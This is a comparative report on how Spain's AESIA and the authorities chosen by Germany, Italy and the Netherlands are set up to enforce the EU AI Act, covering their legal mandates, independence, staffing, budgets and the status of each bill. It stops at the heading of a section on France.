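# Spain's AI agency AESIA and how other EU states chose their AI Act authorities

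## What the AI Act requires, and how Spain built a new agency

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). Member states handle most enforcement, and each chooses its own authorities. Spain created a new body, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), while Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and France chose existing ones.

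### What every state must set up

Article 70 gave each state until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority inspects AI systems on the market or in use, orders corrections and imposes fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. One market surveillance authority also acts as the single point of contact for the European Commission, other states and the public. All these authorities must work independently and have adequate money, staff and equipment. Each state must report to the Commission every two years on whether those resources suffice, according to a dossier on the Spanish bill by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament.

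In some fields, the Act limits which authority a state can choose. Authorities that already regulate the products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, also supervise the AI in them, unless a state names another suitable authority (Article 74(3)). Financial supervisors cover AI that regulated firms use in their financial services (Article 74(6)). For AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires a data protection authority or a body that meets the same independence conditions. Those conditions, set by the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing, include freedom from outside instructions, a transparent appointment procedure, a fixed term and protection against dismissal.

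The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build applications. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, gave the office more authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, though national authorities remain responsible for areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance. The Omnibus also postponed the start of duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The bans have applied since February 2025.

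### An agency built for a draft

Two Spanish laws, of December 2021 and December 2022, provided for a supervisory agency. The Government founded AESIA by royal decree on 22 August 2023 (*Real Decreto 729/2023*; BOE, 2023), almost ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act. In the decree's preamble, the Government relied on a duty in the draft Act to select one "national supervisory authority", which would oversee the Act at home and represent the country in Brussels. The final Act has no such office, so EU law no longer required the central role for which Spain had built AESIA. Spain's own bill now gives large parts of that role to other bodies.

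The decree attaches AESIA to the digital ministry through the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI. As a state agency, AESIA has its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy. But under its founding plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the Secretary of State presides over the agency, chairs its board and proposes its director, who serves for five years. In early 2025 the board had six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director, according to esmartcity.es (2025). The Secretary of State picks the expert, and the plan provides for a larger board with eleven ministry representatives. This degree of government control is ordinary for a body that carries out government policy, but awkward for a supervisor that must also inspect the ministries' AI.

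A Coruña, in Galicia, won the seat in December 2022 under a policy of moving state bodies out of Madrid. AESIA began work in June 2024, days after the appointment of its director, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Staff teleworked at first, then moved into a temporary office in February 2025 while builders renovated the official seat, La Terraza. Because getting civil servants to relocate was expected to be difficult, the plan called for an incentive scheme and set aside about €281,000 for moving costs in 2024.

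AESIA hired more slowly than planned. The plan provided for 23 people in the first year and 41 from 2024, "unless its powers increase", but on 1 August 2025 AESIA (2025) reported around 30 staff, roughly a quarter below target. A competition for permanent posts opened in March 2025 and was still running in February 2026 (AESIA, *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo*, 2026). The posts were not awarded until July 2026 (AESIA, 2026).

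The budget was also modest. For 2024 the plan estimated €2.5 million for staff and another €2.5 million for other costs, nearly half of which was for studies and technical work. The investigation and supervision unit, which would prepare cases against companies, was to start with a head, a specialist and a secretary.

### What AESIA has produced, and whether it can fine

Much of Spain's early work went into helping companies comply. A royal decree of November 2023 set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI systems under an authority's guidance before selling them. The digital ministry ran the sandbox and selected twelve high-risk systems for it. In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides to the Act's requirements, drawing on the sandbox. The agency has since begun to advise other governments. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania as part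 of an EU project on applying the Act in the three countries (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026).

None of this requires the power to punish, but Spanish media have reported that AESIA has it. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) said the agency had had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. La Voz de Ibiza's *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025* had announced the same start date for sanctions on prohibited practices.

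The Act's penalty rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, and they cap fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99 requires member states to write the national rules on penalties, and Spain has not yet done so. According to the preamble to the Government's bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), only a norm with the rank of a statute can define offences, grade penalties and confer sanctioning powers.

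Article 4 of AESIA's charter gives the agency the inspection, verification and sanction functions that European rules assign to it. However, the charter is a royal decree, which ranks below a statute, and the AI Act does not mention AESIA.

Arguably, the offence already exists in Spain, because the Act applies directly in every member state and Article 99 itself sets a maximum fine for the banned practices. Even if it does, Spain must still give someone the authority to impose the fine and a procedure for doing so, and the bill would do both. The press reports therefore overstate AESIA's position. Until the bill passes, a company that AESIA fined would have a strong ground of appeal.

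Under the bill, public bodies would face a formal finding, a warning and corrective measures, but no fines. A company that admits responsibility would get 25% off the proposed fine and another 25% off for early payment, provided it gives up any administrative appeal.

### Who supervises what under the bill

The Government approved a first draft of the bill on 11 March 2025 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) and sent the finished version to parliament on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Congress published the text on 12 June as bill 121/000096. Article 5 of the bill divides market surveillance as follows.

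| Authority | Prohibited practices | High-risk systems and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerable people; social scoring; emotion recognition at work and in education | Critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services, except credit scoring and life and health insurance; most emotion recognition; radio equipment; transparency duties |
| AEPD, the data protection agency, with its regional counterparts | Untargeted scraping of facial images; biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Migration, asylum and border control; biometric identification and categorisation outside policing, courts and elections |
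| CGPJ, the judiciary's governing council | Predicting crime from profiling alone; live remote biometric identification by police | Law enforcement; the courts; biometrics in both |
| Bank of Spain | – | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | – | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | – | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
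| Existing product regulators | – | AI in products under Annex I, Section A, except radio equipment |

The notifying authority for Annex III systems would be the Directorate-General for AI, which is under the same Secretary of State who presides over AESIA. Spain's national accreditation body, ENAC, would help the Directorate-General assess the certifiers. The existing notifying authorities for Annex I products stay in place.

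In the preamble, the Government calls this system of market surveillance "decentralised" and explains that each authority needs expertise in its own field. Its presentation slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), describe centralised governance with AESIA as referee. Both labels are partly accurate, but "decentralised" better describes who decides a case. AESIA would be the single point of contact, coordinate the publication of penalties and chair a joint committee of all the market surveillance authorities. However, the committee's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or any independent administrative authority, including the AEPD. An authority whose decision might affect another's powers must first ask the other authority for a report, due within ten working days, but Article 5 does not oblige it to follow the report.

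AESIA's importance comes mostly from the areas other authorities do not cover. Under Article 5(9), it is competent by default wherever the law names no authority, until the Council of Ministers designates one. For example, the bill removes credit scoring from AESIA's list and gives it to the Bank of Spain and the CNMV, but only for the firms each supervises. On a plain reading, AESIA would oversee credit scoring by a lender that neither supervises.

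A product regulator can also tell AESIA that it lacks the technical, financial and human means to supervise AI. AESIA then takes over inspection and penalties until the regulator gives notice that it has the means. AESIA cannot take over just because it thinks a regulator is doing badly, and the provision does not cover the AEPD, the CGPJ or the financial supervisors. AESIA may not have enough staff to fill in for the regulators of toys, lifts and medical devices, because its plan allowed for 41 people and was based on fewer duties.

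The division matters less to people filing complaints, because Article 9 sets up a single complaints desk at AESIA, which must pass each complaint to the competent authority within ten working days. People can also complain directly to that authority. The authority may investigate, order corrections, open a penalty procedure or close the file with reasons. Filing a complaint does not make the complainant a party to any penalty case, so a rejected job applicant who reports a hiring tool would have no formal standing in a case against its maker.

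AESIA and the AEPD are also most likely to overlap in hiring. The bill gives AESIA responsibility for AI in employment, but these tools process personal data, which the AEPD still regulates. In September 2026 the AEPD warned a company about a planned tool for screening CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026), and two weeks later it announced warnings to two town councils over AI video surveillance (AEPD, 2026). The AEPD already has working powers, so it has in effect started supervising AI before AESIA can. In a legal study of the first draft, Jove Villares (2025) had identified such overlaps as where coordination was most needed, and explored how Spain's regions could take part in supervision. The published bill includes regional data protection authorities in Article 5 and on the joint committee.

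### Independence and the election problem

The table omits one sensitive public use: systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour. An amendment to the electoral law at the end of the bill would assign these to AESIA. For these systems AESIA must satisfy Article 74(8), but it almost certainly does not, because it sits under a Secretary of State and its board is full of ministry officials.

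The Government's answer is the bill's second additional provision, which would have AESIA adapted "in accordance with Article 84" of Law 40/2015, the general law on public bodies. That article lists the kinds of entity that make up the state's institutional sector, from autonomous bodies and state agencies to independent administrative authorities and state-owned companies, but does not describe a legal form. AESIA is already one of the listed kinds, a state agency. The provision also names separate legal personality, its own assets, management autonomy and administrative powers, all of which AESIA's charter already gives it.

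The change is in the next paragraph, which requires the new rules to guarantee full organic and functional independence, freedom from instructions by any public or private body, a transparent process for appointing the leadership, fixed terms, an exhaustive list of grounds for dismissal, and sufficient resources. These requirements closely follow the conditions behind Article 74(8). They also suggest an independent administrative authority, like the AEPD and the CNMV. But the bill doesn't name that form, and under Law 40/2015 only another statute could confer it.

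The operative text requires the Government only to promote the necessary legislation within six months of the law's entry into force, and sets no date for completing the adaptation. In the preamble, however, the Government presents six months as the deadline for the adaptation itself. If the new form needs a statute, parliament would have to pass a second bill.

For elections, the drafters added a safeguard that delays AESIA's designation until its adaptation takes effect, tacitly admitting that the agency is unsuitable in its present form. The safeguard may leave a gap, because AESIA is also the default authority for cases the law does not cover. If election systems count as such a case in the meantime, AESIA would supervise them before it has been adapted; otherwise, nobody would. The Omnibus makes this less urgent, since the duties for these systems start only in December 2027.

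AESIA's other powers, which cover hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the banned practices, would begin without a comparable delay, on the day after the law's publication, while the ministry still ran the agency. Article 74(8) does not govern those areas, but Article 70 still requires independent supervision. The provision states an intention to address the doubts about AESIA's independence, but they remain legally unresolved until a further act passes.

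### Where the bill stands

The bill drew reactions within days of its publication. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported concern from Spain's highest data protection authority and a warning that society "must be vigilant". Tax advisers drafted changes in AEDAF's *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026). Among other things, the bill would make confidential the AI that the tax authorities use against fraud.

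On 8 June 2026 the Bureau of Congress sent the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation, with amendments due by 30 June. That referral was the latest step listed in the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados, and it is still the last recorded step as of December 2026. The text predates the Omnibus by almost four weeks, so deputies may also have to bring it into line with the amended Act. The electoral provision and two others have the rank of organic law, so the Spanish constitution requires an absolute majority of Congress to approve the whole text in a final vote.

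## Germany and Italy: existing national agencies named by law

Germany and Italy have named their AI Act authorities in a statute, which Spain's parliament has yet to do. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. Italy chose its agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity.

### What Germany gave its network regulator

Germany adopted its law implementing the AI Act almost a year after the EU deadline. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the 16 federal states (Länder), cleared it on 10 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' commentary *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published the official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as 2026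 I No. 223. The law's main part is the KI-MIG, an act on AI market surveillance and the promotion of innovation, which has been in force since 29 July 2026.

Under the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless the law names another authority. Its duties cover AI in radio equipment, worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It is also the single point of contact and runs a central complaints desk, which forwards each complaint to the competent authority and tells the complainant where it went. The law sets no deadline for forwarding, whereas Spain's bill allows ten working days.

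The agency must also operate at least one regulatory sandbox. Before the law passed, it opened an AI Service Desk, which offers companies guidance and an online tool for estimating how risky a system is under the Act.

Other authorities keep large areas.

| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | Everything the law does not assign elsewhere |
| Independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur | High-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections, except where a Land's public bodies provide or use it |
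| BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | AI directly connected with the regulated financial business of the firms it supervises |
| Existing product authorities, many of them run by the Länder | AI in products under Annex I, Section A |
| Authorities designated under each Land's law | AI that the Land's own public bodies provide or use; AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising |

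Spain's bill assigns responsibility for each banned practice separately, while in Germany each authority enforces the bans and the transparency duties in its own field.

Special rules apply to federal tax offices. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is breaking the Act in its tax work, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. It may set the ministry a deadline, but if the two do not agree in time, the case passes to the ministry. The government argues that market surveillance must not breach tax secrecy or interfere with tax administration. But the ministry could then judge AI that its own administration uses, which is hard to reconcile with the independent supervision that Article 70 requires.

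Accounts differ on who the notifying authority is. In the memorandum to its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the federal government described the Bundesnetzagentur as one. Simmons & Simmons gives the role for high-risk systems to the BSI, the federal office for information security. Section 3 of the final law is narrower than either account:

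- For products under Annex I, Section A, the authorities that already approve certifiers keep that task. The Bundesnetzagentur is therefore a notifying authority only where other law already makes it one.
- For biometric systems under Annex III, the task goes to the market surveillance authority that Germany must name under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. The BSI fills in until then.

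The law names no notifying authority for the rest of Annex III, where providers check their own systems and need no outside certifier.

### The chamber for sensitive public uses

The digital ministry oversees the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary AI work, so the agency as a whole could not easily satisfy Article 74(8). The government considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it. The government settled on a chamber modelled on the panels that already decide the agency's regulatory cases.

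The chamber's three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the president's vote breaks a tie. A small office supports them, and they can draw on the agency's staff and equipment. While employees work for the chamber, they answer only to its members. The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions. It must send the Bundestag an annual report by 31 March of the following year, starting with a report on 2026.

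The chamber's remit is limited because policing, schools and most courts belong to the Länder, and each Land's own law determines who supervises its public bodies. The chamber would oversee facial recognition software used by the federal police but not the same software used by the Bavarian police, although the company selling it would presumably still answer to the chamber. The Länder supervisors must also satisfy Article 74(8). The chamber also may not review whether the police met the conditions for authorising remote biometric identification, or how they used it in an individual case.

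The Left party objected that the same people lead both the agency and the chamber, and doubted that this meets the Act's standard, according to *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the report of the Bundestag committee that handled the bill. The objection has force because the three members are free of instructions when they sit as the chamber, but otherwise run an agency whose AI work a ministry oversees. The KI-MIG also gives the chamber no separate budget or appointment procedure. Still, the chamber is more independent of government than AESIA, whose board consists mostly of ministry officials.

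Simmons & Simmons raises a more basic doubt about whether Germany's chamber qualifies under Article 74(8). The article allows "an authority designated" under the data protection conditions, which could mean one that already existed, and Germany created the chamber as a new body. Other language versions of the Act are more open, so a court will probably have to settle the question.

### Why the government passed over the data protection authorities

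Germany could have avoided that doubt by choosing its data protection authorities, which the Act names first. The government gave three reasons against them. Splitting the work would create disputes over responsibility. The data protection authorities might also interpret the Act differently, because they focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. Finally, AI specialists are scarce, and several authorities would have to compete for them.

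The data protection authorities had objected to the plan from the first drafts. In September 2025, the Länder authorities warned in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) of a "massive weakening" of fundamental rights. A month later, the joint conference of federal and Länder authorities (DSK) set out its legal case in *Stellungnahme der Konferenz der unabhängigen Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden des Bundes und der Länder* (2025). It argued that its members would still supervise police data under the 2016 policing directive, whatever the new law provided. Adding the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore give the same police system two supervisors, even though the government's stated aim was to avoid duplication.

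The DSK also argued that the constitution barred a federal agency from supervising AI in Länder police forces and schools, as the draft at the time would have allowed. The final law leaves supervision of those bodies to the Länder, which largely resolves the DSK's objection.

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, responded to the government's reasons in the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She called the remark about product regulation a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the Act itself takes the independence of data protection supervision as its benchmark for the most sensitive uses. By then she was asking more for cooperation than for the role itself. She wanted data protection authorities to issue binding guidelines for the market surveillance authorities and to be involved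 in complex cases. The final law requires market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities whose responsibilities are affected, but does not provide for binding guidelines.

The government's best argument is that specialists are scarce. Its argument about divided responsibility is weaker, because the KI-MIG already divides supervision among BaFin, the product authorities, the media supervisors and the 16 Länder.

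### Staff, costs and a centre that cannot give orders

In March 2026 the German government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, about 33 for specialist work and 10 for support, and roughly €13.5 million a year until 2028. AESIA's plan allowed for almost as many people, who also had to set up a new agency. The German government estimated the cost to the country's public administration as a whole at €49 million a year, of which the Länder would pay two-thirds, mainly for supervising products.

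The KI-MIG creates a coordination and competence centre, KoKIVO, at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre advises other authorities on complex decisions when they ask, organises their cooperation and works towards common answers to legal questions that affect several sectors, but it cannot impose an answer. The government's cost estimate includes 6,400 hours of staff time a year for the centre, or about four full-time people. The centre can also bring in outside experts.

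Industry groups supported the centre but were less satisfied with its powers. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed it as the first clear contact for start-ups and smaller firms. VITAKO (2026), which represents municipal IT providers, wanted it to have binding powers of coordination and interpretation, because the Länder would otherwise apply the rules to their public bodies in different ways. The digital industry association Bitkom feared that authorities would reach different conclusions about identical systems, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. Under EU data protection law, a European board can settle such disagreements between national authorities, but the KI-MIG has no equivalent procedure.

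The Bundesrat (2026) complained of duplicate structures and asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to oversee AI in products as well. That would have relieved the Länder of their most expensive task, but companies would have had to deal with a second authority for the same product. The final law leaves AI in products with the product authorities.

The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March 2026, including the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the BSI, Specht-Riemenschneider, and representatives of Bitkom, consumer groups and AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on automated decisions. In June the governing parties amended the bill. The centre may now offer training and testing recommendations on its own initiative, though these are non-binding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag report. It may also set up a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities. Another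 amendment requires the government to evaluate the whole structure within 18 months, and again within three years. The first deadline falls in late January 2028, less than two months after the duties for Annex III systems begin, so the government will have little supervision of high-risk AI to examine in that evaluation.

All three opposition parties voted against the bill in the full Bundestag, heise online reported, although the Left had abstained in committee. The far-right AfD attacked the cost and the number of authorities. The Greens considered supervision too weak and wanted more staff, deadlines for handling complaints, and a chamber housed in a separate independent body, as under Germany's law on online platforms. AlgorithmWatch regretted that there would be no compulsory public register of AI used by public authorities. Parliament also declined to create an independent advisory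 board.

Authorities can impose the fines in Article 99 for breaches of the Act's main duties. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser offences, such as failing to give a regulator required documents. Public bodies are exempt from fines, as in Spain's bill. Simmons & Simmons questions whether the Act permits a complete exemption, because the Act requires states to decide "to what extent" public bodies can be fined.

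### Italy's two government agencies

Italy legislated ten months before Germany. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, names two national AI authorities in Article 20. AgID, the agency for the digitalisation of public administration, is the notifying authority. ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS remain responsible for AI in the financial services they oversee.

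Both agencies have close ties to the prime minister. The prime minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID. ACN's 2021 founding decree puts the prime minister in overall charge of cybersecurity policy, with the power to appoint and dismiss the agency's director general. Article 20 places the committee that coordinates the two agencies in the prime minister's office. AESIA answers to a secretary of state, so Italy's main supervisor is tied to a higher level of government than Spain's.

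The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had put itself forward for the role in March 2024. It argued that supervising AI was closely tied to protecting fundamental rights and that it already had the necessary independence. In its opinion C(2024) 7814 of November 2024 on the Italian bill, the European Commission reminded Italy that supervisors of sensitive public uses of AI must be as independent as data protection authorities. This requirement did not rule out government agencies as supervisors of other uses.

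The Government kept AgID and ACN. Article 20 preserves the Garante's existing powers over personal data, but does not make it a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The article also does not create anything like the German chamber. Based on the wording of the law alone, ACN would supervise police AI, but it would have difficulty satisfying Article 74(8) because the prime minister can dismiss its director.

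### The decree that Italy still needed

Law 132 names the authorities but leaves much of the detail to a legislative decree, which the Government writes under a mandate from parliament. Article 24 gave the Government twelve months, until 10 October 2026. The mandate calls for inspection and sanctioning powers for the authorities, penalties, and specific rules on AI in policing, so the decree is also the obvious place to settle who supervises the police.

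The Council of Ministers gave a draft preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, and parliament received it as Government Act 421. Before the draft becomes law, the Government must obtain opinions from parliamentary committees and the Garante, then approve the text a second time and publish it. The June approval is the last step that can be dated with confidence, so anyone relying on ACN's powers can check the official journal, the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, for a final decree.

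The October deadline could be extended. Under Italy's general rules on implementing EU law, such a mandate runs three months longer if parliament's time for giving its opinion expires in the 30 days before the deadline or later. If the mandate lapsed without a decree, the Government would need a new one from parliament. ACN would still be Italy's designated supervisor, but its fines could be challenged on much the same grounds as AESIA's.

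Supervisors in both countries have had little to enforce under the AI Act, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The Garante brought the best-known Italian cases against AI companies under data protection law. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and later that year it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In Germany, the chamber's first report to the Bundestag is due by 31 March 2027 and should show whether the chamber has opened any cases.

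## The Netherlands and France: supervision shared among existing regulators

The Netherlands plans to divide AI supervision among ten authorities, and France among seventeen. In both countries the data protection authority would take the largest share, a role that Germany and Italy did not give theirs. Both plans need legislation before the authorities can use them to enforce the AI Act.

### What the Dutch regulators advised

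The Dutch government asked two regulators how to organise supervision: the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which enforces data protection law, and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), an economics ministry inspectorate that oversees telecoms and digital infrastructure. Their final proposal, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening*, went to ministers on 7 November 2024.

The two regulators wanted to build on Dutch supervisors' existing aims, mandates and powers, and wanted supervisors to handle the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to companies. But they did not want every inspectorate with an interest in AI to become a market surveillance authority. The Act regulates AI as a product, from developer to user, and many inspectorates do a different kind of work. An education inspectorate, for example, knows more about schools than about the companies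 that sell them software.

The AP and the RDI therefore proposed that a small number of authorities supervise the banned practices and the high-risk uses in Annex III. The other inspectorates would contribute knowledge of their sectors and help set priorities.

The AP and the RDI preferred a single supervisor for the transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Many chatbots and image generators fall outside the high-risk categories or serve several sectors, so dividing them by sector would have left some without an obvious supervisor. They advised giving most of this work to the AP, although the consumer and media regulators already deal with misleading content.

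The existing product authorities would continue to supervise AI in regulated products, with the RDI supplying specialist knowledge. The regulators could not settle every division of responsibility between these authorities. For example, the labour inspectorate supervises professional machinery and the food authority supervises food, but it was not yet clear which would be responsible if faulty AI in a factory machine made food unsafe.

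The AP and the RDI had a stake in the outcome, since they recommended leading roles for themselves. However, the council of national inspectorates and a joint body of digital regulators approved the advice in October 2024. Under the advice, supervisors could take on new tasks only if they received enough money and staff, a condition that later became important.

### The draft act of April 2026

The Dutch government published a draft implementation act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, on 20 April 2026 and opened a six-week consultation. The state secretary for economic affairs wrote to parliament that the cabinet had largely followed the regulators' advice (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2026). Companies would keep their existing supervisors, and AI uses without an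 obvious supervisor would go to the AP to prevent further fragmentation.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP | Most prohibited practices; transparency duties outside finance; biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and elections; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside the financial sector |
| RDI and ILT, the transport and environment inspectorate | AI in critical infrastructure, divided by type of infrastructure |
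| AFM, the financial markets regulator, and DNB, the central bank | Credit scoring, life and health insurance, some prohibited practices and transparency duties in the financial sector |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI of most courts, including the Supreme Court |
| President of the Council of State's administrative law division | AI of that division |
| RDI, ILT and the inspectorates for consumer products and food (NVWA), labour (NLA) and health (IGJ) | AI in products under Annex I, Section A |

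The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* counts eight authorities and lists the two court supervisors separately, while the Dutch government counts ten. Ten is correct, because Article 2.2 of the draft designates both court supervisors as market surveillance authorities. The article contains only seven names, including two ministers in place of the RDI and the ILT. Other provisions add the remaining product inspectorates by amending existing product laws.

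The same drafting technique affects the single point of contact. The government's letter gives the role to the RDI, but Article 2.3 gives it to the economics minister. *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*, by the legal consultancy ICTRecht, explains that the minister would be formally responsible but delegate the work to the RDI. That puts the contact point inside a ministry, much as AESIA sits under a secretary of state in Spain. This is less of a problem in the Netherlands because the AP, which is independent of government, would supervise policing, migration and elections.

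The draft would also make one AP board member, other than the chair, responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could take no decision under the Act without that member's vote. The AP would have to separate its AI staff from its data protection staff, except for shared support services.

This supervisor would be slightly less independent than the rest of the AP. Under Article 6.2, the economics minister could set policy rules on how the AP runs its part of the sandbox and cooperates with other authorities, which departs from Dutch data protection law. The article excludes the sensitive public uses covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act. Germany, by contrast, had to create an independent chamber inside an agency that a ministry oversees.

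### Finance, the courts and the sandbox

The financial sector has two supervisors because in the Netherlands the AFM oversees how firms treat customers and DNB oversees their financial soundness. The draft does not follow that division exactly. Broadly, each authority would check high-risk AI at the firms it licenses, so DNB would examine a bank's credit-scoring model. But the AFM would enforce the transparency duties at that bank, along with the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

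The AFM objected in its feasibility assessment, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). It argued that protecting consumers from unfair AI was its own task, and asked for both authorities to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each from its own perspective. It also warned that its cases could be traced to an AI system that only DNB may examine. The two supervisors would then have to agree on whether the system was high-risk and whether anyone had broken the rules.

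According to the government's letter, DNB and the AFM would both enforce the transparency duties in finance, but the draft names only the AFM. For the prohibited practices, the draft lists the AP, the AFM and DNB, and leaves the division of firms among them to a later ministerial regulation. NVB, the Dutch banking association, said in the consultation that the basic structure was clear but that the division of tasks needed clarification.

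The draft gives the courts' supervisors few powers. The AI Act forbids supervision that interferes with judicial independence, so Article 2.5 of the draft exempts the courts from its whole enforcement chapter. The procurator general and the division president could not impose fines or use that chapter's powers to order corrections. Annex III of the AI Act also covers AI that helps settle disputes outside the courts, for example in arbitration, but Article 2.2 of the draft names no supervisor for it.

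The authorities would run one regulatory sandbox together. Each would advise on the systems it would later supervise, and if a system fell under several authorities, any of them could admit it. An authority could limit the number of places it offered. The sandbox would provide legal and technical advice, but no computing equipment or data, and it could not suspend any rules. If a developer wanted to reuse personal data in the sandbox, the AP would advise on whether the Act allowed it.

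Outside the courts, the draft would give authorities broad enforcement powers. They could fine companies up to the Act's maximum amounts and recover their costs from them. Inspectors could use a false identity to access an AI system when their work required it, for example by posing as a job applicant to test a hiring tool without alerting the company. They would have to write a report afterwards. However, the AFM pointed out that the draft doesn't let authorities publish warnings or penalties, a power it considers important for effective supervision.

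### Overlap, money and delay

Under the draft, all the authorities would have to sign a cooperation protocol that includes agreements on interpreting the Act as uniformly as possible. The AP and the economics minister, for whom the RDI would act in practice, would coordinate supervision and build expertise for the others to use. But they could not impose an interpretation, and the chapter on cooperation contains no procedure for settling disputes. Germany's coordination centre has the same weakness.

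Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) collects written questions from five parties in the lower house. The right-wing JA21 asked which authority would take the lead when responsibilities overlapped, and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. The liberal VVD complained that the government had described its decision to spread supervision without justifying it. The Christian Democrats asked whether the AP could handle so many new tasks.

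That last question depends largely on money. The government's letter left open whether supervisors would receive extra funding or have to change priorities within their existing budgets. The AP's total budget is due to fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). The AFM had budgeted for four full-time staff and now considers that too few. It already licenses about 6,600 firms and would also have to enforce some of the AI rules at about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that DNB licenses. It expects to fund the additional staff from its current budget but cannot yet estimate its IT costs.

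The AP had complained about delay before the draft appeared. In March 2026 it set its "AI Impact Barometer" to red and warned the new cabinet that organisations were adopting AI faster than the government was clarifying the rules and their supervision, ICTRecht reports. The AP also warned of unsafe and discriminatory algorithms and said that effective enforcement was not yet always possible. In its April letter, the government wrote that it had chosen careful design over meeting the Act's deadline.

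In a memo, the economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering said it expected the bill to go to the council of ministers around the summer of 2026 and then to the Council of State, which advises on legislation. After that, the government can submit it to parliament only once it has found all the money for it.

In a motion of 17 November 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, El Boujdaini and two other members of parliament stated that the government had still reserved no funds for AI supervision from 2028. They asked it to report, before the 2027 spring budget memorandum, on what supervisors needed. If the government was keeping to its own condition on funding, the bill was probably still some way from reaching parliament in December 2026. Both chambers would then have to pass it, leaving little time before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December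 2027.

### France's seventeen authorities

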